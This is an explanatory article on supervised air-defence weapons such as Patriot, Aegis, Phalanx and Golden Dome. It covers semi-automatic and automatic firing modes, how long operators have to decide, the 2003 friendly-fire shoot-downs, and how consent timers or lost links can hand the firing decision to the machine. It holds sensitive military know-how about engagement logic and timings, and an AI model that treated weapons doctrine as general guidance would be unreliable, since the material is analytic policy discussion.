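# Automatic firing modes in supervised weapons: how control passes from the crew to the machine, and how wrongful deaths follow

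## What a supervised weapon is and who decides to fire

A supervised weapon is one that can select and fire at targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Most defend against air attack. A radar finds an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft, a computer works out whether it is a threat, and a launcher or gun tries to destroy it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense policy that governs such weapons, uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system".

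Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Radars and fire-control computers have improved since then, but the operating principle has not changed, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). These weapons differ from ordinary ones in having a gap between the human decision and the shot. The operator of an ordinary weapon picks a specific target and decides where and when to attack it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on the subject, describes a period after an autonomous weapon is deployed when it can apply force without anybody's direct approval.

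Air-defence systems have two firing modes, and crews can usually choose between them. In semi-automatic mode, the system proposes a target and fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless a person stops it. A handover occurs when the firing decision passes from the crew to the machine, whether or not the crew chose it.

### From radar echo to launch

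Suppose an unknown object is flying towards a battery of Patriot, the American long-range surface-to-air missile system. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) divides the response into watching the airspace; detecting, tracking and identifying the object; evaluating the threat and assigning a weapon; engaging; and assessing the result.

At detection the radar has a return from something of possible military interest, and the crew knows nothing else about it. The system opens a track, which is its running record of the object's position, speed, course and presumed identity. It then has to answer two questions that are easy to run together. Classification is the judgement of what kind of object this is, for instance a cruise missile or a fighter aircraft. Identification is the judgement of whose side it is on. (Army doctrine files classification under identification,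 next to "discrimination", which means telling a real target from a decoy.)

Identification is the harder of the two for aircraft, since both sides may fly the same type. One tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Despite its name, IFF can confirm only friends, as SIPRI points out. An enemy bomber gives no valid answer, and neither does an allied jet with a broken transponder. Army doctrine nevertheless lets commanders treat the lack of a proper friendly code as one ground for declaring an aircraft hostile, alongside an actual attack or an apparent attack posture. Crews also use procedural identification, checking whether the aircraft is where friendly aircraft should be, at the right height and time and on the right heading. During operations they generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military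 aircraft into the system to mark out zones where it is safe to shoot.

The U.S. Army's rules for ballistic missiles are simpler. Because these missiles have a distinct flight profile, the Army bases its rules on trajectory and generally presumes that the missiles are hostile. Classifying a track as a ballistic missile therefore mostly determines whether it is treated as hostile. If the system wrongly classifies an aircraft as a ballistic missile, much of the checking that might have saved the aircraft no longer applies.

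Next the system estimates what the object will hit, where and when, and assigns a launcher to it. Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket-defence system, calculates where a rocket is likely to land and whether that spot is worth using an interceptor to protect. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships at very short range, checks only whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path meets the ship, and how fast it is going, none of which shows who sent the object. The gun engages only objects whose speed falls within limits that the crew can adjust.

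All of this can take very little time. SIPRI gives six seconds from detection to launch for Rapier, a British short-range missile system.

### Who acts in each mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has worked on and around Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, sorts an engagement (the act of firing at a track, from the decision to the hit, miss or abort) and the steps before it into four stages. Laid out by mode, they look like this:

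| Stage | Machine's part | Person's part, semi-automatic | Person's part, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: what is it, and whose? | Radar detects and classifies the object | Adds outside information and context | Same |
| Orient: is it hostile and a valid target? | Supplies the track data | Builds a picture of the situation and applies the rules of engagement | Same |
| Decide: fire or not? | Waits for authorisation, or fires without it, depending on mode | Must authorise, or the system does not fire | Must halt the engagement, or the system fires |
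| Act | Fires, and the missile manoeuvres to the target | Can abort the missile in flight | Same |

The difference between the modes is larger than the single changed row, "decide", suggests. In semi-automatic mode, the missile doesn't launch until the crew has finished observing and orienting. In automatic mode, it can launch while an operator is still working out whose aircraft it is. After that, the operator can use the answer only to decide whether to abort.

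Hawley regards semi-automatic Patriot as a modest step up from its predecessor, the Hawk missile system, and automatic Patriot as a break with it. His main complaint is that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while the system keeps running. The U.S. Army's February 1997 field manual for Patriot units, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, does give the operator power to override any automatic engagement decision. That is compatible with Hawley's complaint, because being able to cancel a decision gives the operator much less influence than helping to make it.

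An order called "engage hold" stops the system from automatically engaging one specified track while leaving it in automatic mode. The U.S. Army lists the order only for Patriot and THAAD, a missile-defence system that intercepts at higher altitude. It uses the order mainly to avoid starting a second engagement of a target while the first is still running.

### Approval, veto and silence

When a weapon requires approval, it does not fire if the operator does nothing. When the operator has only a veto, the system takes the shot unless the operator stops it. Both arrangements keep a person at the console, and a visitor to the control van might not be able to tell which one was in force.

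An operator may fail to respond because she has frozen, is busy with another track, or has not made up her mind. In semi-automatic mode, the system then holds fire, and a real missile may get through. In automatic mode, it fires unless she stops it, so it may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, or launch at a target that does not exist. Neither default is safe in general. A crew facing one ambiguous aircraft in crowded airspace should want the system to wait for approval, but the same crew may well want it to fire by default when twenty ballistic missiles are approaching the city it defends.

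The two tasks also require different knowledge. An operator needs a reason to shoot in order to approve, but to veto she needs a reason to believe the machine is wrong, and she must have it before a deadline set by the machine's speed. Once the weapon has fired, she cannot stop gun rounds, but she may be able to stop a missile by ordering "hold fire." This emergency order requires crews to stop missiles already in flight from intercepting, if that is technically possible. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue to the target.

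Much of the literature calls these arrangements "human in the loop" (approval) and "human on the loop" (veto). The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised category. The match is loose because the loop terms often describe how a crew is currently using a weapon, while whether it counts as a supervised weapon depends on what it can do. A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode has a human in the loop, but it is still a supervised weapon because the crew can switch it to a mode in which it fires by itself.

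### Standing permissions and positive orders

A crew does not decide in a vacuum, whichever mode it is in. Commanders tell air-defence units in advance what they may shoot at, using weapons control orders (the Army's term is "weapons control status"). There are three:

- Weapons hold is the strictest. Units may fire only in self-defence or when proper higher authority orders it.
- Weapons tight is the normal status. Units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
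- Weapons free is the loosest. Units may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

A commander can set the status for a weapon system, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft, so one battery may be "free" against missiles and "tight" against jets at the same time.

The weapons control status may determine whether the allied jet with the broken transponder is fired on. Under weapons free, the jet is a permitted target if it isn't identified as friendly. Weapons tight protects it better, but not completely, because the missing transponder code can count towards identifying it as hostile.

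All three are standing permissions or restrictions that cover a class of targets for a period of time, not a particular aircraft. A positive order is an explicit human instruction to fire at a particular target. In American doctrine the order is "engage", one of the fire control orders that commanders use to control fire case by case, which the U.S. Army calls positive control. Standing rules fall under procedural control. Most units use a mixture of the two. An engagement authority typically controls Patriot shots at aircraft with orders by voice and data link. Units with short-range weapons against rockets and small drones cannot wait for an answer from higher command, so commanders delegate the decision to the lowest level and rely mostly on standing rules.

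Weapons control status and firing mode are separate settings that are easily confused. Under weapons free, a crew in semi-automatic mode has wide permission to fire but must still authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system can fire without a positive order from anyone, using a standing permission and criteria entered earlier. If those criteria follow a weapons-free status, the system may launch just because an aircraft does not answer and the operator does not react.

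The split between approval and veto also exists one level up, between headquarters and the battery. Under centralised control, a higher echelon must authorise each engagement. Under decentralised control, it monitors the battery and steps in by exception, which amounts to a veto. The Army uses the confusing term "autonomous operations" for a third arrangement, in which a unit has lost all communication with its headquarters and its commander takes full responsibility for firing under the existing rules. The term refers to the commander's autonomy, and the battery's computers may be in either mode.

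Terms like these can be more reassuring than they should be. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley reports that nobody ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, decision makers would declare the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### The weapons that have an automatic mode

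Long-range air and missile defences are the largest and most capable family. They include Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on many American warships. Aegis's full automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Systems in this family choose among many targets over a wide area. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once, at up to 250 kilometres. Airliners and friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace, so identification matters most for this family.

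Close-in guns such as Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper protect a single ship or base. SIPRI assumes, without firm evidence on each navy's rules, that they normally run in automatic mode because they are the last line of defence. It also found that few have identification friend or foe (IFF) systems.

Rocket and drone defence overlaps with both. Iron Dome covers a city or a stretch of border, while the land version of Phalanx, known as C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), covers a base. On a ship, Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, but the land version engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI links this restriction to the higher risk on land of collateral damage and of wrongful engagements, meaning shots at friendly, civilian or non-existent targets.

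Vehicle protection systems are a borderline case. They shoot down anti-tank rockets a few metres from an armoured vehicle, which leaves the crew no time to approve or veto individual shots. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, that distance falls to 10 metres. The crew can supervise the system only by switching it off or overriding it.

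Sentry guns are turrets that watch a border or perimeter and detect people by heat and motion. They cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Of the three models SIPRI found, two could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control. The South Korean company DODAAM designed the third, the Super aEgis II, to do everything by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM offered three settings: approval, supervision and no supervision. It said that all its users had chosen approval. Anduril, an American defence company, markets a newer weapon, the Altius drone, with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

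SIPRI found in 2017 that at least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems and that 63 had deployed more than one type. It also counted 17 models of vehicle protection system, seven of them in use. The figure of 89 is nine years old, and it does not show how many countries could let a weapon fire without approval, or how many do, because SIPRI's map covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems together.

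### "Crisis mode"

"Crisis mode" is a loose description of when crews use automatic fire, which is when an attack comes too fast for a person to approve each shot, or when it is a saturation attack, with more simultaneous targets than the defenders can handle one by one. The phrase is not an official term, and no switch on a Patriot console is labelled with it. The U.S. Army recognises centralised, decentralised and autonomous modes of control, and Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic firing modes. The closest official wording is in U.S. Department of Defense policy, which makes special provision for supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The description fits Patriot and Aegis fairly well but, if SIPRI is right, fits close-in guns badly, because automatic fire is the ordinary setting for their crews.

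## Why and how crews switch to automatic fire

Crews hand the firing decision to the machine mainly because they run out of time. A simple case shows how quickly that happens.

### How many missiles one operator can handle

Suppose a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 25 km away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. (The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles, so a radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away.) The crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second.

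The missile takes 20,000 ÷ 300 = 66.7 seconds to fly from 25 km to 5 km. The interceptor takes 5,000 ÷ 900 = 5.6 seconds to meet it there. The last useful moment to launch is therefore about 61 seconds after detection.

That is long enough to check one missile. But suppose several arrive together, and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each track and approve a shot. The first four approvals take 60 seconds, and she would finish the fifth at 75 seconds, when that missile is 2.5 km away. In semi-automatic mode, the ship does not fire at the fifth missile, even though the radar has tracked it from the start and the ship has interceptors left.

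Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Last useful launch after detection | Missiles one operator can handle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 s | 4 |
| Each decision takes 10 s | 61 s | 6 |
| Each decision takes 60 s | 61 s | 1 |
| The missile flies at 900 m/s | 17 s | 1 |
| The radar detects it at 50 km | 144 s | 9 |
| The crew keeps time for a second shot, with 5 s to see whether the first one hit | 47 s | 3 |

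At 15 seconds per shot, the operator could keep up all day with missiles arriving 15 seconds apart, but not with five at once. The total number of weapons fired in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to whether crews needed automatic fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that warships defeated hundreds of Houthi drones in the Red Sea, but the choice of mode depends on how many came at once and how fast they flew. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second would leave the same operator more than six minutes, enough for 26 decisions.

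Aegis was designed for an attack in which Soviet ships and bombers would fire large numbers of cruise missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously. The U.S. Navy expected such an attack and knew that its existing weapons could not cope, according to Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran Aegis ballistic missile defence at the U.S. Missile Defense Agency at the time of his talk, *Maritime Security Dialogue*, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in about 2021. Attackers have since added supersonic sea-skimming missiles, ballistic missiles and hypersonic missiles, and they can fire a mixture of types at the same patch of ocean. Faster missiles leave the crew less time to decide, and larger raids require more decisions in that time.

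Defenders can also gain time by detecting missiles farther away. Some Aegis ships can fire at a missile beyond their own horizon, using targeting data from other sensors. In the example, doubling the detection range more than doubles the number of missiles one operator can handle. But Druggan warned that data from other sensors arrives later and with more error about where everything is.

The assumed 15 seconds for the human step is towards the fast end of the range in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gives rough times for the steps in a Patriot engagement. Detecting the launch and gathering information takes 20 seconds. The officer in charge then takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the expected impact point and the identity of the target. Choosing a launcher and loading data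 into the missile takes another 20 seconds.

Bertuccelli also gave flight times for two Iraqi missiles, three to four minutes for the Al Samoud and six to seven for the Al Hussein. If a crew could use all of a three-minute flight, and the two 20-second steps happened once for the whole raid, 140 seconds would remain for human decisions. That is enough to decide on 14 missiles at 10 seconds each, but only two at 60 seconds each. The real numbers would be lower because the interceptor has to reach the missile before it lands. Hawley thinks the details of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex, and the time too short, for a person to take part directly.

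The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised autonomous defences against attacks that leave too little time for people to respond. SIPRI counted 89, but its figure included semi-automatic systems.

### Weighing a missed missile against a wrong shot

Bertuccelli asked why Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war would stay in automatic mode when the radar was known to produce false targets. Lack of time does not explain this. Part of his answer was that failing to launch could be a far deadlier mistake than shooting down a friendly aircraft. He estimated that the first could kill thousands of people, while the second would kill fewer than ten.

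His figures imply a very low threshold for firing. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real missile. Suppose that an unanswered missile kills 1,000 people, that a wrong shot kills 10, and that an interceptor always stops a real missile. Firing saves more lives than it costs when

*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 1%. A crew that believed these numbers should fire at a track that was 98% likely to be false.

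The result depends heavily on what the missile would do. If an unanswered missile would kill one person on average, because it has a conventional warhead and is heading for open ground, the threshold rises to 91%. Fear of chemical or nuclear warheads pushes it back down, and Bertuccelli lists that fear among the pressures on Patriot crews. The interceptor's reliability matters too. If it stops half of the real missiles, the threshold in the original case is still only about 2%. If it never works, there is no reason to fire at all. (Bertuccelli quotes Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, putting Patriot's intercept rate at "possibly even 0%".)

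This is a good argument for shooting at a doubtful track when there is no time to learn more, but a much weaker one for leaving the system in automatic mode all day. A crew with a minute to spare can safely check a track for 15 seconds, and the check may save an aircraft. A crew that chooses automatic mode accepts the risk of a wrong shot for every track that meets the criteria, including those a person could easily have ruled out.

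Holding fire can also kill people. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. The drone arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant treat this as a failure to tell the two drones apart. Automatic fire might have destroyed the attacker, or it might have hit the friendly drone and missed the attacker.

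In another of their cases, faster automation would not have helped. Drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

### Patriot: logic from a nuclear missile shield

Patriot's automatic mode came from a weapon built for a very different battle. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the engagement algorithms from Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

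Once operators authorized Safeguard to fire, its computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. There were no airliners at that altitude to hit by mistake, and anyone using the system would already have been facing a catastrophe. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly, civilian and enemy aircraft may all be present and the chance of misidentifying a track is considerably greater.

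Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies supported the opposite view for attacks by aircraft, because the algorithms were too "brittle" to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. Patriot had it anyway because the logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

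Patriot crews switched to automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army had upgraded Patriot from 1988 onwards to give it a limited defence against short-range ballistic missiles, and engaging those missiles took more automation than the semi-automatic mode offered. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came out of the war with great confidence in the system. The Army kept relying on automatic mode while reducing crews' experience and training, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

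Hawley considers the automatic mode necessary against a saturation attack of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling every step. But he objects that the Army put Safeguard's logic into Patriot without examining how different the two jobs were, and then used it imprudently.

#### Three settings

A Patriot crew has to keep track of an identification mode as well as a firing mode. A U.S. Army field manual lists automatic and semi-automatic modes for engagement, and separate automatic and manual modes for identification. A person can therefore identify targets while the system is set to fire by itself, or approve each shot while the computer identifies targets.

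Launcher readiness is another separate setting. Launchers can be on standby or ready, and the effect of making them ready depends on the engagement mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system launches if a person approves |
| Automatic | No launch | The system launches at any track that meets its criteria, unless a person stops it |

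Switching launchers from standby to ready amounts to an order to fire when the system is in automatic mode and already following a track that meets its criteria. In semi-automatic mode, the same step only prepares the launchers. One of the 2003 shoot-downs happened after an officer who did not intend to fire ordered the launchers made ready.

Putting the launchers on standby lets commanders take a second look without leaving automatic mode. But the last human action before a launch then no longer looks like a decision to fire at a particular target.

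#### Who controls the mode, and when the veto expires

Bertuccelli, citing a newspaper interview, writes that a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. In automatic mode, neither has to do anything for the system to fire.

The operators work the mode switch under guidance from higher command, which can also take away their permission to shoot. Patriot units are controlled by the Air Force, which required specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence, after the second accident in 2003. Hawley pointed out that there is often no time to get such authorisation before a ballistic missile arrives, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. He wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

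Before launch, the crew can stop an automatic engagement or put the launchers on standby. After launch, the crew can still abort the missile until it reaches the target.

The operator has more or less time for that last chance to abort depending on when the system fires. In the example from the start of this section, an interceptor launched at the last useful moment flies for 5.6 seconds. One launched at detection flies for about 21 seconds and meets the missile almost 19 km out. Firing immediately therefore gives the operator longer to abort, but it cuts the time between detection and interception from 67 seconds to about 21. If the track is really a friendly aircraft, the crew loses more than two-thirds of the time it had to find out. Waiting preserves that time but may rule out a second shot if the interceptor misses a real missile.

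### Aegis: rules set in advance

Before an attack begins, an Aegis crew decides much of what the system will do. The crew enters rules, which the Navy calls weapons doctrine, and the system follows them. The crew also sets rules for identifying tracks and for what appears on its displays.

Druggan described four levels of automation:

- Manual: people do everything.
- Semi-automatic: the system suggests an action.
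- Automatic: the system carries the engagement up to the point of launch, and in some cases can launch.
- Auto-special: the crew has set the system to full automatic, which it does only in certain situations.

The mode names are a little misleading. Even in Aegis's "auto" mode, the crew can choose to keep a person in the final step, so "auto" doesn't always mean that the system will fire unless somebody stops it.

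A separate switch, which the transcript calls the "fire integrity switch", allows or prevents missile launches. When it is in the non-firing position, even auto-special cannot launch a missile. The people on watch control the switch, and the ship's captain is accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship, whichever mode the crew has chosen. Returning the switch to non-firing stops further launches but does not recall missiles already in the air.

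Druggan emphasised that people choose the level of automation. Rich Calabrese, who directed surface navy mission systems at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, put more emphasis on how little time they have. In *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, a War Zone interview from about the same period, he said that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously and that how far it does so depends on how much the crew trusts it. He said events move so fast that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop". Operators can still veto what the system is about to do, which is called "command by negation", and newer software gives them probabilities or reasons for its choices.

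Calabrese's company sells the automation, so he had an interest in presenting it as necessary. But the two accounts are compatible, because a captain can have a real choice about which rules to enter and very little chance to reconsider them when missiles come over the horizon ten minutes later. In *The shield of the fleet*, a U.S. Navy article, Watermolen (2025) writes that Aegis reduces the process from detection to engagement to seconds, with operators selecting the weapon and the computer working out when and how to fire it. By that description, people still have a step to perform, but they may not have enough time to question whether the target was identified correctly.

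Druggan was more willing to automate advice than firing. He wanted artificial intelligence to point out clues that operators might miss. For example, two aircraft flying close together away from an airport are probably not commercial, and neither is one turning as hard as a fighter. He said decisions about when to engage were different because the Navy cannot blame an algorithm for a mishap and its officers insist on a say in how much of combat to automate.

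Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to Hawley's study, rejects the argument that Aegis already shows autonomous weapons to be acceptable. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says a robot hunting for targets alone would be like an Aegis ship that its crew had put in "full auto-special", pointed at enemy territory and abandoned. On a real ship, people supervise the system and can turn it off. His comparison helps distinguish supervised defence from unsupervised attack, but it doesn't establish how much the people aboard could stop in the last few seconds.

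### Close-in guns and sentry guns

Phalanx leaves the crew much less time than an interceptor missile does. Suppose it begins firing when a missile is 2 km away. At 300 metres per second, the missile will hit the ship in less than seven seconds. An operator who needs 15 seconds to approve a shot would be too slow to stop even a single missile.

The crew therefore has to exercise most of its control before the gun fires, by deciding whether to put it in automatic mode and what range of target speeds it should accept. Once the gun is firing, a crew member who notices a mistake can try to stop it but cannot recall the rounds already fired. The captain of an Aegis ship is responsible for every weapon fired from it, so the captain presumably also decides the gun's mode, although an officer on watch may be the one who changes it.

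The case for automatic fire is weaker for sentry guns that guard borders. A person running at 5 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 500 metres, which gives an operator time to look through the camera, issue a warning and ask a superior. Several people running at once could still overload one operator. But the operator also judges whether the person is a soldier or a civilian, which the gun can't do.

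It is unclear how much anyone uses the automatic option. DODAAM said that all users of its South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, had chosen the approval setting, but this is a manufacturer's account of its own customers. Those customers also still have the automatic option, and may want it during an invasion even if they feel safe with approval in peacetime. In the supervised setting, a person can stop the gun until it fires, while in the unsupervised setting nobody is watching to stop it.

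### Automatic fire for some targets only

A crew can let the system fire automatically at one kind of target and still approve each shot at the others. Patriot can do this to some extent, although Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. The batteries in the second 2003 accident were in an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles.

In the 61-second example, suppose that eight tracks appear at once and all leave the same amount of time. The computer classifies six as missiles and two as aircraft. If the operator has to approve every shot, she has time for only four tracks. If the system handles everything automatically, it can engage all eight, but nobody checks the aircraft before it fires. If it handles only the missiles, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each aircraft, twice as long as when she had to approve every shot.

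The arrangement in the last case looks clearly better, provided the computer has sorted the tracks correctly. But it does not protect a friendly jet that the computer has labelled a missile. The system may launch at the jet while the operator is studying the two tracks labelled as aircraft. Limiting automation by type of target therefore exposes fewer aircraft to automatic fire, but those still exposed are the ones the computer has misclassified.

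Crews can add other limits, such as speed or direction of flight. A jet that the computer has wrongly labelled as a missile might escape if it is flying too slowly to meet a speed rule. But each added rule may exclude a real missile that behaves unexpectedly, and gives the crew another setting to remember. An operator cannot tell what the system will fire at just from knowing that it is "in automatic", because that depends on which rules are set.

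Hawley finds that Patriot lacks "decision leverage points", and filters like these do not supply them, because the crew sets the filters and then waits for the results. Aegis's graded modes and preset rules give the crew more choices than a single switch would, but the crew still makes most of those choices before the attack.

Crews can use only the controls that designers have given them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity in military AI are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It therefore calls for certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot supports the point about design, since its operators worked for decades with logic borrowed from Safeguard. Even so, commanders changed how its automatic mode worked in practice by putting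 the launchers on standby, without changing the algorithms.

### Golden Dome

The United States is now planning a much larger supervised defence, Golden Dome, a national missile shield that would connect sensors and interceptors on the ground, at sea and in space. In April 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimated its cost at about $185 billion through delivery in 2035. In his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Guetlein, 2026), he describes a coalition of companies building the command-and-control system but does not address who would decide to fire.

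In March 2025, an Army official named Lozano described how the service might prepare autonomous units for Golden Dome, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). The Army would list what human operators do at each terminal, then identify the data that leads them to act. It would turn their decisions into rules and write AI algorithms to apply them. This could work well for routine decisions that operators can explain, but it is less promising for the unusual cases that made Patriot's algorithms brittle, because operators may never have faced those cases and so have no decisions to copy.

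By February 2026, another defence official, Holmes, described AI as a way to present options quickly to decision-makers, which sounds like semi-automatic control. But she also said that more autonomy would reduce the number of personnel (Breaking Defense, *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, 2026). These aims can conflict in a large attack. In the example above, two operators working separately could approve shots at eight missiles, and one could approve only four. Cutting the crew from two to one would make automatic fire necessary at five missiles instead of nine, even if the official policy on human approval did not change.

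Officials used stronger language later in the year. In April, Guetlein called the planned shield "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). According to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, wanted to replace isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed with an automated network that responds in milliseconds. Nobody can approve a shot that quickly, but Piper may have been describing how fast the network should pass on information rather than how fast it should fire.

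On September 14, 2026, Guetlein gave the clearest account of the firing decision. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more and more automated as the threat accelerates. This is the crisis handover already familiar to Patriot and Aegis crews, but on a national scale.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and agree that its automation should be adjustable, but they object that Guetlein's description leaves out who adjusts it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then carry out alone, and what it should do about a track that could be a missile launch or debris. An enemy who learned what triggers the change could also provoke it deliberately.

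These questions are hardest for interceptors in orbit. An orbiting interceptor can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning and the interceptor is within range. In an attack with hundreds of launches, the system would have to match interceptors to missiles within seconds, and Gopalaswamy and Dant think a person would not have time to approve each shot. They want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel's Home Front Command does for its missile warnings. In the Israeli system, a radar detection can trigger a public warning without any human decision.

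The Israeli example shows that people can prepare rules for a machine before a crisis and test them against real launches. It is less reassuring about firing, because firing by mistake could destroy something that was never a threat, which is far more serious than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

The first version of Golden Dome may be much less novel than the plans for space suggest. Guetlein said in September that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "coercive decapitation" attack, and that the full system would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could consist largely of the existing interceptors in Alaska, with some changes, plus Patriot and THAAD batteries. In that case, some of its first crews would use Patriot's existing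 firing modes, including the automatic one that began with Safeguard.

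## How a weapon can take over without the crew choosing it

A weapon could switch to automatic firing without a command from the crew because nobody answered a prompt, a radio link dropped, or software classified the operator as overloaded. A Patriot crew that selects automatic mode knows it has done so, but a crew whose weapon switched without a command might still believe that nothing will fire without its approval. This is one kind of mode confusion, an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in or what that mode will do.

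No fielded weapon is publicly known to start firing by itself because its operator is distracted. Researchers have built systems that take over tasks from overloaded operators, but only in simulators. Some weapons do continue an attack after losing contact with their operators, and the Soviet Union built a nuclear command system that reacted to a loss of contact with the country's leaders.

| Trigger | Input | Rule | Action | How it fails |
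|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent timer | A prompt that nobody has answered | When time runs out, silence counts as approval | The system fires | The operator was still checking, or was holding fire on purpose |
| Lost link (loss of communication with the operator) | No signal for a set time | Follow the behaviour loaded before launch | The weapon returns, waits, continues or searches | It attacks something the operator would have spared |
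| Adaptive automation | Signs that the operator is overloaded or has missed something | Past a threshold, shift work to the machine | The machine identifies tracks or, in principle, fires | Deliberate caution looks like overload |
| Perimeter | Prior activation, silence from command, signs of nuclear explosions | If all are present, release launch authority | A bunker crew or, on some accounts, the system itself orders the launch | An accident resembles an attack on the leadership |

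### Consent timers

In semi-automatic mode, the weapon does not fire if the operator does nothing, but with a consent timer it fires unless she refuses before the time runs out. Standard automation theory includes this arrangement. At one step of the ten-step scale in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the computer gives a person limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

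The operator on the ship in the earlier example needs 15 seconds to check each track. Suppose eight tracks appear at once and each prompt has a 30-second timer. She answers two prompts before the timers run out, and the system fires at the other six tracks. If only one track had appeared, she would have had 15 seconds to spare. A crew that trained mainly on single targets could use this system for months, think of it as semi-automatic, and learn only during their first large raid that it is mostly automatic when many tracks appear at once.

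A 60-second timer would let her answer four prompts. The system would still fire at the other four tracks without approval, but only about one second before the last useful moment to launch. If a weapon must have such a timer, that is the best time for it to expire, because an earlier deadline needlessly takes decisions away from the operator.

The closest published design comes from two Dutch researchers, de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* (2009). They describe a safety net for warships that is triggered by distance rather than time. If the crew has not identified a track or engaged a hostile missile by a certain range, the work passes to the machine. They do not specify that the machine should launch a weapon without further approval.

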